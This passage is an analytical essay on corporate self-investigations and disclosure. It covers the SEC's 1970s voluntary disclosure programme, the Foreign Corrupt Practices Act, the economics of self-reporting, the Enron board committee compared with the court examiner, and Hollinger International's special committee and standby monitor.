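| Subsidiaries paid commissions to government employees hired as sales consultants in two countries | $81,000 |
| A subsidiary returned part of an inflated payment to an export agent | $150,000 |

The total comes to almost $600,000. The treasurer may have done his job properly, because he had been looking for political contributions and some of the payments came later. But a board that stopped after his inquiry would have believed the company had no problem.

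The Commission decided that Company C did not have to disclose the payments. They related to about a tenth of 1 percent of its business, and senior managers had apparently not known about them. The company had acted to stop the payments and had opened its books to the SEC. The Commission still suggested that disclosure might be good for relations with shareholders, and the company published something.

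The decision is defensible on size, but the SEC's guidance on what managers knew supported both disclosure and non-disclosure. A payment might not need disclosing if senior managers neither knew nor should have known about it, but the rule on payments unknown to the board applied whatever their size. Company C arguably fell under both. The result in such a case depends on who decides, and shareholders couldn't check the decision without the facts that the SEC had allowed the company to withhold.

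Hills also asked Moss to keep the eight companies' names secret, because others might stop coming forward if Congress could publish what they had told the SEC in confidence. The subcommittee released the study anyway. In a letter of June 29, Hills (1976) still feared that the release could harm the program, but he called the subcommittee's oversight beneficial and proposed closed meetings for future disagreements.

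In *Federal Regulation and Regulatory Reform*, published in October 1976, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations again urged the SEC to verify all published disclosures and publish the results. It wanted the SEC's access to company files written into court judgments, so that a judge could punish a company that refused. It also wanted companies to identify every official who had known about an illegal or questionable payment. These proposals would have brought the voluntary programme much closer to the court-ordered model, but fewer companies would probably have volunteered.

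### What Congress did in 1977

The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* compares the rival plans before Congress. Senator William Proxmire wanted to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, which US law did not yet prohibit. Senator Frank Church and a task force appointed by President Ford preferred compulsory disclosure, because they doubted that anyone could enforce a ban abroad. Elliot Richardson, who led the task force, also thought that a ban and a disclosure rule would work against each other, presumably because companies are less willing to report a payment if making it is a crime. The SEC asked for laws that would prohibit falsifying company records and misleading auditors, and require companies to keep proper internal controls.

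President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on December 19, 1977, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The Act combined Proxmire's ban with much of the SEC's plan. It prohibited US companies from bribing foreign officials to win business, and it required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. The SEC could now act against false books even if it could not prove where the money had gone.

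Congress did not make the investigation model compulsory. The SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution* notes that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 contained no formal rules to ensure that directors were independent. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) notes that the law does not require companies to report their own violations, so disclosure remained voluntary after 1977.

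The SEC's own advisers also wanted to limit the purpose of disclosure. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Corporate Disclosure* (1977) advised the agency not to adopt disclosure rules mainly intended to regulate corporate conduct. In the committee's view, the SEC could require information for investors but would exceed its authority if it tried to serve other groups. The voluntary programme had arguably both informed investors and regulated conduct, since Hills counted the end of the payments among its main successes.

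### When disclosure pays

Suppose a company that has found misconduct would lose 10 units by disclosing it and 50 units if caught hiding it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the company would lose 50 × *p* units on average by hiding the misconduct. It would lose less by disclosing only when 50 × *p* is greater than 10, which means *p* must exceed 20 percent.

A regulator can change this result by reducing a company's loss from disclosure, punishing concealment more heavily, or detecting it more often. The SEC reduced the loss from disclosure by accepting generic statements and suing volunteers less often. If that loss were 5 instead of 10, a company would do better to disclose whenever its chance of being caught exceeded 10 percent. In 1976 the chance of being caught must have seemed unusually high, because Congress, prosecutors and the SEC were all looking for the same kind of payment.

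The chance of being caught was apparently much lower over the following decades. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 US enforcement actions against publicly traded companies for foreign bribery from 1978 to May 2013. They used the characteristics of the companies caught to estimate how many others had paid bribes, and concluded that a bribe-paying company had a 6.4 percent chance of facing enforcement action. At that rate, the expected cost of hiding in the example is only 3.2. An average company would gain by coming forward only if disclosure cost less than 3.2 or being caught hiding cost more than 156.

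The 6.4 percent is rough, because nobody can observe the companies that were never caught. It may be too high for this purpose, since it includes companies that faced action after reporting themselves, and most violations of the Act come to light that way, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. On the other hand, a company that has just finished an internal investigation may be more likely than average to be caught, because its employees, lawyers and auditors now know what happened and any of them might talk. *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) describes a spirits company that lost its chance of credit for disclosure because a former employee had already copied American and Indian authorities into an email about the alleged misconduct.

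The calculation also treats the company as one person, but a chief executive who took part in the payments may lose the job immediately after disclosure. If the executive loses 40 by disclosing and 50 by being caught later, disclosure is in the executive's interest only when the chance of being caught exceeds 80 percent, even though the shareholders would gain from it at any chance above 20 percent. This is a good reason to leave the decision to directors who were not involved in the payments.

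Honest people who took no part in misconduct may still decide not to disclose it. Treasury & Risk's *Many Firms Loath to Report Bribery* (2012) quotes a former federal prosecutor who had represented many companies with "highly ethical" managers that reasonably chose not to disclose, and instead fixed the problem and improved their controls. That may stop the bribery, but investors never learn of it.

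### What investors punish

Part of the cost of disclosure is a fall in the share price. Karpoff and colleagues studied companies that had faced enforcement after the 1977 Act, so their results are only indirect evidence of how investors treated the companies that volunteered in 1976. The results do suggest that investors care more about financial fraud than about bribery. Companies charged only with bribery lost an average of 2.6 percent of their share value when it came to light, while thirteen companies that also faced charges of financial fraud lost 33.1 percent.

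The researchers separated direct costs, such as fines and legal fees, from the remaining loss, which they attributed to damaged reputation. This reputational loss averaged 18.8 percent of share value at the companies with fraud charges and was negligible at the others. Investors seem to have cared far more about unreliable accounts than about bribes to foreign officials.

This fits the SEC's emphasis on false records, but it doesn't prove that hiding a bribe makes the losses thirteen times worse. The fraud charges were not directly related to the bribery, and the thirteen companies had also paid larger bribes and won larger benefits. For the companies without fraud charges, the business won through bribery was on average worth at least as much as all the costs of getting caught. Such a company has little financial reason to stop paying bribes and even less to disclose them.

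### Whether cooperation lowers penalties

The SEC offered volunteers a smaller chance of being sued, but later evidence suggests that a company that investigates itself may be more likely to be charged. *SEC Enforcement* (Files, 2011) examined companies that had corrected their published accounts. It counted a company as cooperating if it voluntarily started an independent investigation, whose results it usually passed to the SEC, and found that such investigations made SEC action significantly more likely but reduced the company's penalties. The published version, *SEC enforcement* (Files, 2012), suggests that cooperation may help the SEC build a successful case.

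Files found that companies that announced the misconduct sooner were less likely to face SEC action and paid less if they did. But companies that put the correction in a press release headline were more likely to face action than those that mentioned it less prominently. If the SEC focuses on the most visible corrections, companies have a reason to make theirs less prominent.

In a larger study, *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*, Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012) analyzed 1,059 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2011. They counted a company as cooperative if the enforcement documents recorded that regulators had given it credit for cooperating. Credit reduced the penalty by about 35 percent, or $6 million on an average penalty of $17.3 million. The reduction was 47 percent when there was an independent investigation whose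 results regulators could see.

Cooperation also raised the estimated chance that regulators would charge the company itself, from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. If a company that escapes charges pays nothing, cooperation still lowered the expected penalty from about $13.1 million to $9.9 million. This rough estimate leaves out legal fees, shareholder lawsuits and any fall in the share price, and it counts companies that cooperated without receiving credit as uncooperative. *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value* (Rasmussen, Files and Martin, 2018), a later version covering 1,162 actions, found that remedial action and self-reporting best explained which companies got credit.

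The evidence on foreign bribery alone is weaker. Bruce Hinchey's study of cases from 2002 to 2009, reviewed on the Global Anticorruption Blog, found that companies that reported themselves paid somewhat larger penalties relative to their bribes. Hinchey did not adjust for the seriousness of the conduct or the strength of the evidence, and companies may be most likely to report the cases they can't hide. Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis adjusted for company size and the size of the bribe, and found slightly lower penalties for companies that reported themselves, but the difference could have been due to chance. JD Supra's *NYU Paper on FCPA Enforcement* quotes Davis as saying that they could not rule out some leniency. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the benefits of voluntary disclosure* (Leasure, 2016) did find a benefit, but only for bribes below a certain amount, which would mean that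 companies that had paid the largest bribes had the least reason to report them.

The Justice Department has since tried to make the reward more predictable. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces its policy from a 2016 trial program for foreign bribery to a March 2026 policy that covers almost the whole department. The 2016 program offered up to 50 percent off the lowest recommended fine to companies that reported themselves, cooperated and fixed the problem. Companies that did everything except report themselves could get up to 25 percent off. In 2023 the department raised these limits to 75 and 50 percent.

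The calculation with 10 and 50 applies here too. Under the 2023 limits, a company that discloses might pay 25 percent of the lowest recommended fine, while one that waits and cooperates only if caught might pay 50 percent. Disclosing therefore leads to lower fines on average if the chance of being caught exceeds 50 percent. Under the 2016 limits, the figure was 67 percent. A discount for disclosure achieves little if the discount for late cooperation is almost as large. The department's stronger offer is not to prosecute, in which case the company gives up its illegal profits but pays no fine.

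Companies still can't be sure of qualifying. Gaskin reviewed nearly two dozen enforcement actions and found nine in which the company got credit for timely disclosure, but only two of those indicated how quickly it had acted. The chemicals company Albemarle waited more than nine months after confirming misconduct in one place, which the department considered too late. Panasonic Avionics investigated bribery allegations, chose not to report them, and paid $137.4 million after the SEC asked for documents. Companies that made the same choice and never received such a request do not appear in these figures.

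## Enron, 2001–2003: a board committee and a court-appointed examiner compared

After 1977 companies could still design their own investigations, and in 2001 the directors of Enron, a large energy trading company in Houston, did so without a court order or a settlement with the SEC. Enron went bankrupt five weeks after their inquiry began, and the bankruptcy court later brought in a second investigator with much stronger legal powers. The two inquiries covered some of the same deals, so comparing them can help show how much the power to compel evidence matters.

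Enron's problems became public on October 16, 2001, when it announced an unexpected after-tax charge of $544 million and told analysts that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. Both related to deals with LJM2, a partnership that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created and ran with the board's permission. The SEC began asking questions, and on October 28 the board set up a special committee to investigate Enron's dealings with such partnerships.

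### The committee's members and their conflicts

The board first appointed three existing directors who were not employees to the committee. It then recruited two new directors, Raymond Troubh and William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, who replaced two of the original committee members. The third, Herbert Winokur, stayed. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), he had been a director since 1985, had chaired the board's finance committee during the events under investigation, and had taken part in decisions the committee was now judging.

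The committee dealt with this by dividing responsibility for its conclusions. Only Powers and Troubh took responsibility for the passages on the board. Powers had a conflict too, because Enron's main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, was a major donor to his law school. Troubh and Winokur therefore took responsibility for the passages on the firm, which left Troubh as the only member responsible for the whole report.

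A committee without such ties would have been better, but readers could at least see who had made each judgment. Powers and Troubh concluded that the directors had failed in their oversight and should never have let the finance chief run partnerships that traded with the company. Winokur's presence evidently didn't prevent this harsh criticism, though an outsider can't tell whether it affected which questions the committee asked.

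The committee's lawyers, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, interviewed more than 65 people and reviewed over 430,000 pages. The committee finished on February 1, 2002, a little over three months after the board created it. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) records that the report came out the next day, a Saturday, and that Powers was due to testify before Congress the following Monday.

### How Talon improved the accounts

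Powers and colleagues found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and that Michael Kopper, who worked for him, had made at least $10 million. They considered the effect on Enron's accounts more serious. Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion over the five quarters from mid-2000 to September 2001.

Much of this depended on an accounting rule about special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task. A company could treat such an entity as an outside party if an independent owner controlled it and kept at risk an investment equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. The company could then record gains on deals with the entity and leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet.

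Enron owned stakes in other companies and had to include any change in their value in its quarterly earnings. By 2000 many of the stakes had risen sharply, and Enron wanted to protect itself against a fall. A company normally hedges this risk by paying an outsider to bear any later loss. Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for that to be practical, so in April 2000 it created an entity called Talon, the first of four known as the Raptors.

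LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon. Enron put in a $50 million promissory note and its own shares, or rights to them, with a market value of $537 million. Because Talon could not sell the shares for three years, Enron valued them about 35 percent lower, at $350 million. Talon gave Enron a promissory note for $400 million in return. On paper, Talon had assets of $430 million, debts of $400 million and $30 million of outside money, about 7 percent of its assets. By Enron's calculation, Talon could absorb losses of almost $217 million, made up of LJM2's $30 million and the $187 million by which Enron had marked down the shares.

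But LJM2 got its money back before Talon hedged anything. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option that would be valuable only if Enron's share price fell a long way, and Talon then paid $41 million to LJM2. Within about four months, Fastow's partnership had recovered its $30 million and made another $11 million. The accountants treated the payment as a profit on the investment, so Talon's books still showed $30 million at risk.

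Talon then agreed to cover any fall in the value of certain Enron investments, including its stake in Avici Systems, a public company. The two sides reached this agreement in mid-September 2000, when Avici's shares traded at about $95.50, but they dated it August 3, when the shares hit their all-time high of $162.50. At the end of September the price was $95. Enron could therefore claim $67.50 a share from Talon, or nearly $75 million, to offset its loss on Avici. With the true date, it could have claimed only 50 cents a share, or about half a million dollars.

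This did not make Enron richer, because Talon had little to pay with except Enron's own shares. In the committee's words, Enron was "hedging with itself". When Enron's share price and investments both fell, the Raptors could not pay what they owed. By March 2001 they were $504 million short, but Enron propped them up with more of its own stock and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. It stopped supporting them in September and took the pre-tax charge of $710 million ($544 million after tax) that set off the inquiry.

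Excluding that final charge, Enron's reported pre-tax earnings over the five quarters were $1.5 billion. Without the Raptors, they would have been $429 million. The $286 million profit Enron reported for the last quarter of 2000 would have been a $176 million loss.

The committee worked most of this out from Enron's own records and from employees who agreed to talk. A committee without subpoena powers can evidently explain very complicated misreporting if the company's files contain both sides of the deal. Motives were harder to establish. The documents showed that Enron had backdated the Avici agreement, but the committee found no direct evidence of why anyone had chosen August 3.

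### What the committee could not find out

The committee wrote that it had "no power to compel third parties to submit to interviews" or to produce documents. Fastow, Kopper and Ben Glisan, who became Enron's treasurer in 2000, refused to answer most or all of its questions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed the committee some working papers but would not provide copies or let it interview staff who knew about the deals. Fastow's partnerships and their investors gave it no documents, and the committee had seen few of the e-mails that technicians were still recovering from archive tapes. It warned that evidence from the people and firms that had refused "could affect our conclusions".

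These gaps left important questions open. Chewco, an entity Kopper ran, had at least $6.6 million less outside money than it needed, and correcting that error cut Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million. The committee couldn't determine whether the people involved had been careless or had put their own interests first.

The committee also could not fully explain how Fastow had profited from an earlier hedge on Enron's shares in the internet company Rhythms NetConnections. Fastow had told the board that he would not benefit from the Enron stock behind that deal. When Enron ended the hedge in 2000, his family's foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months through a new partnership, Southampton Place. Most of the employees who had invested alongside him would not discuss the investment in detail. The hedge's original investors, vehicles of the banks Credit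 Suisse First Boston and NatWest, refused to provide documents or interviews.

The committee's narrow mandate may have mattered even more than these refusals. The board had asked it to examine only partnerships connected to Fastow and other employees, so it did not examine the special purpose entities Enron used in many other parts of its business.

### A second investigator

In April 2002 Arthur Gonzalez, the judge in Enron's bankruptcy, ordered the appointment of an examiner, an outside investigator who reports to the court. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, chose the Atlanta lawyer Neal Batson from at least two dozen candidates, according to the Department of Justice. Batson could issue subpoenas, and the Los Angeles Times article *Court Examiner for Enron Nominated* reports that he could also waive attorney-client privilege to read what Enron's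 employees had told its lawyers.

Batson also had conflicts, since some of Enron's banks and auditors were clients of his firm, Alston & Bird. The court handled these conflicts more strictly than the Powers committee had handled its own. CFO magazine reported that a separate examiner, Harrison Goldin, investigated those companies.

| | Powers committee | Batson |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Enron's board | The US Trustee, with the court's approval |
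| Time taken | Three months | Seventeen months |
| Subject | Partnerships connected to Enron employees | Special purpose entities throughout Enron, and the people and firms involved |
| Evidence from outsiders | Voluntary | Subpoenas |
| Main law firm's fees and expenses | $4.5 million | $85.6 million |

Batson's wider mandate let him estimate how misstated Enron's accounts were as a whole. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) describes six accounting techniques, including hedges like Talon. Together they produced 96 percent of the $979 million in net income that Enron reported for 2000. Without them, it would have made about $39 million. They also let Enron report debts of $10.2 billion when it actually owed $22.1 billion.

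Philip Cook, the lawyer who led the tax part of Batson's inquiry, described eleven of Enron's tax deals to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Philip C. Cook* (2003). In one, called Teresa, Enron moved its headquarters building into a partnership so that it could later claim more than $1 billion in extra tax deductions on it. Enron began counting the expected savings as profit immediately, which added $229 million to its reported profits between 1997 and September 2001, even though the deal increased its taxes by about $131 million over the same period. The eleven deals added $886.5 million to net income in all, and none of them appeared in the Powers report's account of the partnerships.

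### The banks

Batson's other major addition was his account of the banks. Some of Enron's largest disguised loans were "prepays", in which a bank gave Enron cash through a set of commodity trades that largely cancelled each other out. Enron had to repay the money, as with a loan, but it reported the cash as income from its operations and left the obligation out of its debts. According to Southeast Missourian's *Examiner says banks knew of Enron schemes* (2003), Batson found that Citibank and J.P. Morgan Chase had helped devise these deals, which covered $5 billion in loans, and had known that Enron was misrepresenting its finances.

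A U.S. Senate investigation exposed the prepays before Batson did, examining more than $8 billion of them at a hearing in July 2002. Batson went further by working out what the banks might owe. In his third report, he found enough evidence for a court to conclude that six banks had behaved so unfairly that their claims on Enron, worth over $5 billion, should rank behind those of other creditors. His final report added three banks with claims of over $1 billion.

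Batson asked only whether there was enough evidence for a judge or jury to decide a claim, even if other evidence pointed the other way, so his conclusions were not verdicts. Using the same test, he concluded that a court could find that Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's two most senior executives, had ignored warning signs. He also thought a court could find that some outside directors had breached their duties by approving the Rhythms and Raptor hedges, but he did not assess any director individually.

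### Was it worth the money?

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Applications for Compensation and Reimbursement of Expenses* awarded Alston & Bird about nineteen times as much as the Powers committee's lawyers. The comparison is imperfect because the order leaves out the committee's first five weeks of work, which came before the bankruptcy. *Enron Examiner Billed Estate for $100 Million* (Lin, 2003) put the total bill for Batson's investigation at more than $100 million and called the inquiry almost certainly the most expensive of its kind in US history.

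The possible benefits were also large. In September 2003 Enron sued several banks for more than $3 billion. Shareholders had recovered almost $7.3 billion by late 2007, mostly from financial institutions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron case legal tab*. If Batson's work raised that sum by even 2 percent, the gain exceeded his costs. But the money for those costs would otherwise have gone to Enron's creditors, and nobody has shown how much his reports contributed to the recovery. Lin noted that several of the lawsuits began before Batson had published anything.

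The Powers report cost much less than Batson's and arrived when people most needed it. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says* described the Powers report as a road map for federal investigators. Batson's final report received little press coverage, partly because newer corporate scandals had replaced Enron in the headlines.

### What the power to compel evidence explains

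Batson had subpoena power, but Fastow, Glisan, Skilling, Richard Causey (the chief accounting officer) and Jeff McMahon (a former treasurer) invoked the Fifth Amendment. Lay gave him a single day's interview that was not under oath. Skilling, Causey and McMahon had answered questions from the Powers committee, which could not compel them to. Batson had to use the committee's interviews with Lay and Skilling as part of his evidence against them. A voluntary inquiry that starts quickly may get answers from people who will refuse to talk once they fear prosecution.

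Legal power also does not seem to be the main reason Batson found the tax deals. They took place in Enron's own tax department, and the committee could probably have investigated at least their effect on the accounts if the board had asked it to. The same applies to much of his estimate of Enron's true debts. In November 2001, while the committee was at work, Enron's executives told their bankers that the company had $38.1 billion of debt, although its balance sheet showed only $13 billion.

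The Rhythms deal gives better evidence that the power to compel disclosure matters, because both inquiries examined it. Batson concluded that a court could find some of the banks had known of Fastow's wrongdoing and had helped him get around restrictions set by Enron's board. The committee could not get documents or interviews from the banks' investment vehicles. More time and money would have helped it analyze such evidence, but would not have obliged the banks to hand it over.

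However, Batson had obtained a significant amount of his material under confidentiality agreements, and in December 2003 Gonzalez refused to give shareholders the transcripts of Batson's interviews with bank executives. The shareholders suing Barwick in 1979 had won access to the investigators' notes, but Enron's shareholders got only Batson's published account of what the bankers had said.

The comparison can't show how much Batson would have found if subpoena power had been his only advantage. He also had over five times as long as the committee, far more money and a much wider mandate, and the effects of these advantages can't be fully separated. However, a board can widen a mandate by voting, while it needs a court or a regulator to force a bank to provide evidence. Enron's directors could have asked their committee to investigate the tax deals and the disguised loans in October 2001,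 but they did not.

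## Hollinger International, 2004–2007: a committee with a monitor on standby

Unlike Enron, Hollinger International had a controlling shareholder, Conrad Black, who had enough votes to replace the board, including the directors investigating the company. Hollinger was a Chicago company that owned the Chicago Sun-Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Jerusalem Post. Black was its chairman and, until November 2003, its chief executive, and he was the main person under suspicion. In January 2004 the SEC and the company therefore agreed to a court order that named a successor to the investigating committee in advance, in case Black got rid of it.

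### Black's control of the company

Black held about 30 percent of Hollinger International's equity but about 70 percent of the votes, according to the SEC's complaint. He held them through his private company, Ravelston, which controlled a Canadian company called Hollinger Inc. Hollinger Inc. owned all of Hollinger International's Class B shares, which carried ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carried one. Sun-Times Media Group's *Form 10-Q* (2006), a quarterly report that Hollinger International filed under its new name, shows that Hollinger Inc. by then had 19.1 percent of the equity but still had 69.2 percent of the votes.

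This structure gave Black a reason to take money out of the company. The special committee's *Report of Investigation*, by Paris, Savage and Seitz (2004), shows that in 2001 Ravelston owned 77.8 percent of Hollinger Inc., which owned 32.1 percent of Hollinger International. When a dollar left Hollinger International, Ravelston therefore bore only about 25 cents of the loss, and other shareholders bore the rest. If the dollar went to Ravelston or its owners, they gained about 75 cents overall.

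The board set up the committee in June 2003, after large shareholders complained about payments to insiders. Its members were Gordon Paris, an investment banker; Graham Savage, a former finance chief of a Canadian media company; and Raymond Seitz, a former US ambassador to Britain. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the SEC, was the committee's counsel.

By November 2003 the committee had found that Hollinger Inc., Black and three other executives had received $32.15 million in payments that neither the board nor its audit committee had approved. Black resigned as chief executive but remained chairman. He agreed to repay his share with interest and to help find a buyer for the company or its assets. In December he refused to testify to the SEC, invoking the Fifth Amendment, and in January he indicated he would miss even an extended deadline for repayment. The SEC told the court that insiders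 who had received the money appeared to be obstructing the committee.

### The order of January 2004

The SEC sued Hollinger International on January 16, 2004, and the company consented to an order the same day. The order had three main provisions on the investigation:

1. The company had to keep the committee in being until it had finished its work, which included suing people and recovering money as well as investigating.
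2. The committee had to give the court and the parties a written report within 120 days. The SEC later agreed to extend this to August 20 and then to August 30, so the committee took almost twice as long as planned.
3. If a "triggering event" occurred, Breeden would become special monitor, with authority from the court to complete the investigation, file reports and pursue the lawsuits.

The SEC announced that the monitor would protect shareholders if anyone impaired the committee's authority "in any way". The order defined the triggering events more narrowly. Paris and colleagues list seven:

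1. The board passed a resolution that dissolved the committee before it had certified to the court that its work was complete, reduced its powers or narrowed its investigation.
2. Anyone removed a committee member from the committee or the board.
3. Anyone removed any director before the end of the director's term.
4. A sitting director who wanted to stay failed to win re-election.
5. A new director joined without the support of 80 percent of the board or of the shareholders, depending on which of them was voting.
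6. Someone joined the committee without the consent of all its current members.
7. The SEC applied to the court for a monitor.

Only the seventh event depended on the SEC. Under the decrees of the 1970s, the SEC had to go back to court if a committee ran into trouble. The other six events required no proof of bad faith or of harm to the investigation. They also left Black little reason to dismiss the committee, because he would then have faced the same lawyer with a judge's authority behind him.

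However, none of the six automatic events concerned the quality of the committee's work, so if the committee had produced a superficial report, the remedy would still have depended on the SEC. The order was designed to stop obstruction, which was the more urgent danger at Hollinger.

### Black's response

The board removed Black as chairman on January 17, and on January 18 he agreed to sell his controlling stake to the British businessmen David and Frederick Barclay. On January 23 he used Hollinger Inc.'s votes to change Hollinger International's by-laws. According to a Delaware judge's account, part of which The Independent printed, the changes required the board to be unanimous on any significant decision and abolished a committee that the directors had created to respond to the sale. Black also tried to use the new by-laws to curtail the special committee's powers.

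The order seems not to have covered these changes, because its first triggering event was limited to resolutions by the board and Black had acted as a shareholder. The SEC could have applied for a monitor, but the company sued in Delaware, where Vice Chancellor Leo Strine declared the by-laws ineffective and blocked the sale. The order would have been stronger if it had covered any attempt to limit the committee, whoever made it.

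Hollinger Inc. also asked the court in Chicago to cancel the order. It argued that the SEC and Hollinger International had made a deal that restricted its right to vote as controlling shareholder. The objection was serious because Hollinger Inc. had never agreed to the terms. On March 1 Judge Blanche Manning provisionally struck out the sections that could interfere with that right, but she suspended the ruling until she had heard more argument. In May she decided that any interference was incidental, justified and consistent with Delaware law. Hollinger Inc. could still elect the directors it wanted, but a monitor might then be appointed.

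### The monitor takes office in 2006

The clause took effect two years after the order. At the annual meeting on January 24, 2006, the company nominated seven directors and Hollinger Inc. nominated two of its own, Stanley Beck and Randall Benson. Hollinger Inc.'s *Status Update* (2006) records that shareholders elected all nine. Hollinger Inc. had about 66.8 percent of the votes, enough to elect directors by itself but not to reach 80 percent. Even if every share had voted, it would have needed about two fifths of the remaining votes to reach that threshold. Somers (2006), in *KPMG Off The Hook In Hollinger Scandal*, reported the day after the meeting that Breeden had become special monitor.

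By then Black had lost control of Hollinger Inc. He had resigned from its board in November 2004, a receiver had taken over Ravelston in April 2005, and an Ontario judge had approved a new board for Hollinger Inc. that July. Beck was a former chairman of the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's equivalent of the SEC, but an automatic trigger applies to such a person just as it does to one of Black's allies.

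There was still some reason for caution, because Beck and Benson had joined the board of Hollinger International, which was suing their own company, Hollinger Inc., for damages. The board kept them off all its committees. Shareholders re-elected them in June 2006, with the monitor still in place. On July 6 Hollinger Inc. countersued for fraud, and a week later both men resigned from Hollinger International's board.

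Breeden's actions as monitor are much less clear. The committee was still working, so he did not have to take over its investigation, and he may have served mainly as a deterrent. Sun-Times Media Group told investors in 2006 that Hollinger Inc. could not control it, despite having more than two thirds of the votes. Editor & Publisher's *Sun-Times Media Group's Key Shareholder Wants Sale Of Chain* quotes a later promise by Hollinger Inc. not to interfere with the special committee's mandate. The order probably contributed to this restraint, but so did the Delaware rulings and Black's departure.

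### What the committee reported

The committee interviewed more than 60 witnesses, reviewed nearly 750,000 pages and met more than 40 times. It reported on August 30, 2004 that Black, his deputy David Radler and their associates had taken more than $400 million from the company in seven years. That amount was 95.2 percent of the company's adjusted net income for 1997 to 2003.

The $400 million combines different kinds of payments. The board had never approved the $32.15 million that the committee found in 2003. It had approved another $52.9 million connected with the sale of newspapers to the Canadian company CanWest, but the committee believed Black had misled the directors to get their consent. The committee also objected to the annual management fees that Hollinger International paid Ravelston, which asked for $30.7 million for 2001 alone. The directors knew about these fees, and people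 could reasonably disagree about how much Ravelston's services were worth. The secret payments of $32.15 million are therefore much clearer evidence of misreporting than the $400 million total.

Most of the secret payments were disguised as "non-compete" payments. The buyer of a newspaper often pays the seller to promise not to start a competing paper nearby. This money normally goes to the company that sold the newspaper, but at Hollinger some of it went to Hollinger Inc. and the executives.

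The committee's evidence is particularly detailed for $5.5 million that four executives received in February 2001. On Friday, February 2, Radler had asked how much remained in the reserves the company had set aside for expected costs, and an accountant named McBride answered him. The following Monday, McBride wrote that Radler had directed him to make four payments, effective December 31, 2000. Black and Radler each got a check for $2,612,500, and two other executives, Jack Boultbee and Peter Atkinson, each got one for $137,500, all dated December 31. McBride charged about $4 million to the reserves, so the payments reduced reported profit by only $1.5 million.

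Three days after McBride's memo, the company's lawyer, Mark Kipnis, sent out non-compete agreements, also dated December 31, for the executives to sign. In them, the four men promised not to compete with American Publishing Company, a Hollinger subsidiary, for three years after leaving Hollinger. But the subsidiary had already sold almost all its newspapers. Kipnis told the committee that he had thought the agreements were silly.

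Radler first told the committee that he couldn't remember why the company had made the payments. He later said that Black had suggested a bonus, and that he thought the money had replaced $5.5 million in management fees owed to Ravelston. The committee checked this with McBride and Hollinger Inc.'s finance chief, who said the company had paid Ravelston the $5.5 million in fees too. Radler also said that the buyer of some other newspapers had wanted the agreements. The committee dismissed this because the buyer already had the promises it needed and was not connected to the subsidiary. Atkinson eventually conceded that his payment and agreement had been improper.

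In April 2001 the same four men received another $600,000. This time they signed no agreement, and there was no sale to justify one. McBride charged the payments to reserves left over from earlier sales to two companies, Paxton and Forum.

Hollinger International's annual report, filed in March 2002, mentioned the payments to the executives but falsely stated that the independent directors had authorized them and that they were necessary to complete sales. The company corrected this in a press release in November 2003, nine months before the committee finished. On August 31, 2004, the day after the committee submitted its report to the court and the SEC, the company attached the full text to a Form 8-K. It filed an amended version that December.

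### What later proved true

Courts and regulators later examined parts of the committee's case, and the amounts became smaller as the required proof became stricter.

| Source | Subject | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Special committee, August 2004 | All the money taken by Black, Radler and their associates | Over $400 million |
| SEC fraud complaint, November 2004 | Non-compete payments | $85 million |
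| Delaware court, June 2004 | Repayments by Black and Hollinger Inc., with interest | $30 million |
| Criminal jury, 2007 | Fraud in the payments of February and April 2001 | $6.1 million |
| Conviction that survived appeal | Fraud in the payments of April 2001 | $600,000 |

The SEC's $85 million closely matches the sum of the $32.15 million in unapproved payments and the $52.9 million from the CanWest sale. The SEC did not include the management fees in that figure, but in its complaint it also accused Black and Radler of selling newspapers too cheaply to a company they owned, including one for a dollar.

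The Delaware case was the clearest confirmation of the committee's work. Black argued that he had agreed to repay the money only because the committee had withheld documents suggesting that the directors knew about the payments. Strine replied that Black had signed several of the relevant public filings himself, and found no reason to doubt the committee's diligence. The documents that supposedly showed approval did not list the amounts or the executives who would be paid. An appeals court upheld the repayment order in April 2005. However, Strine had to decide only whether Black was bound by his agreement and whether the company had properly approved the payments, not whether Black was guilty of a crime.

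Radler settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations and agreed to pay $28.7 million, which was to go to the company. Hollinger Inc. settled for $21.3 million, but the SEC credited what the company had already received under the Delaware judgment, so this settlement brought in no new money.

The criminal case had a more mixed result. Radler pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Black. In December 2005 the U.S. Department of Justice announced racketeering and obstruction charges against Black, alleging among other things that he had removed boxes of documents from a Toronto office despite a court order. In July 2007 a jury convicted him of three counts of fraud and one of obstruction but acquitted him of nine other counts, including racketeering. SEC Actions' *Hollinger Settles* gives Black's sentence as about six and a half years.

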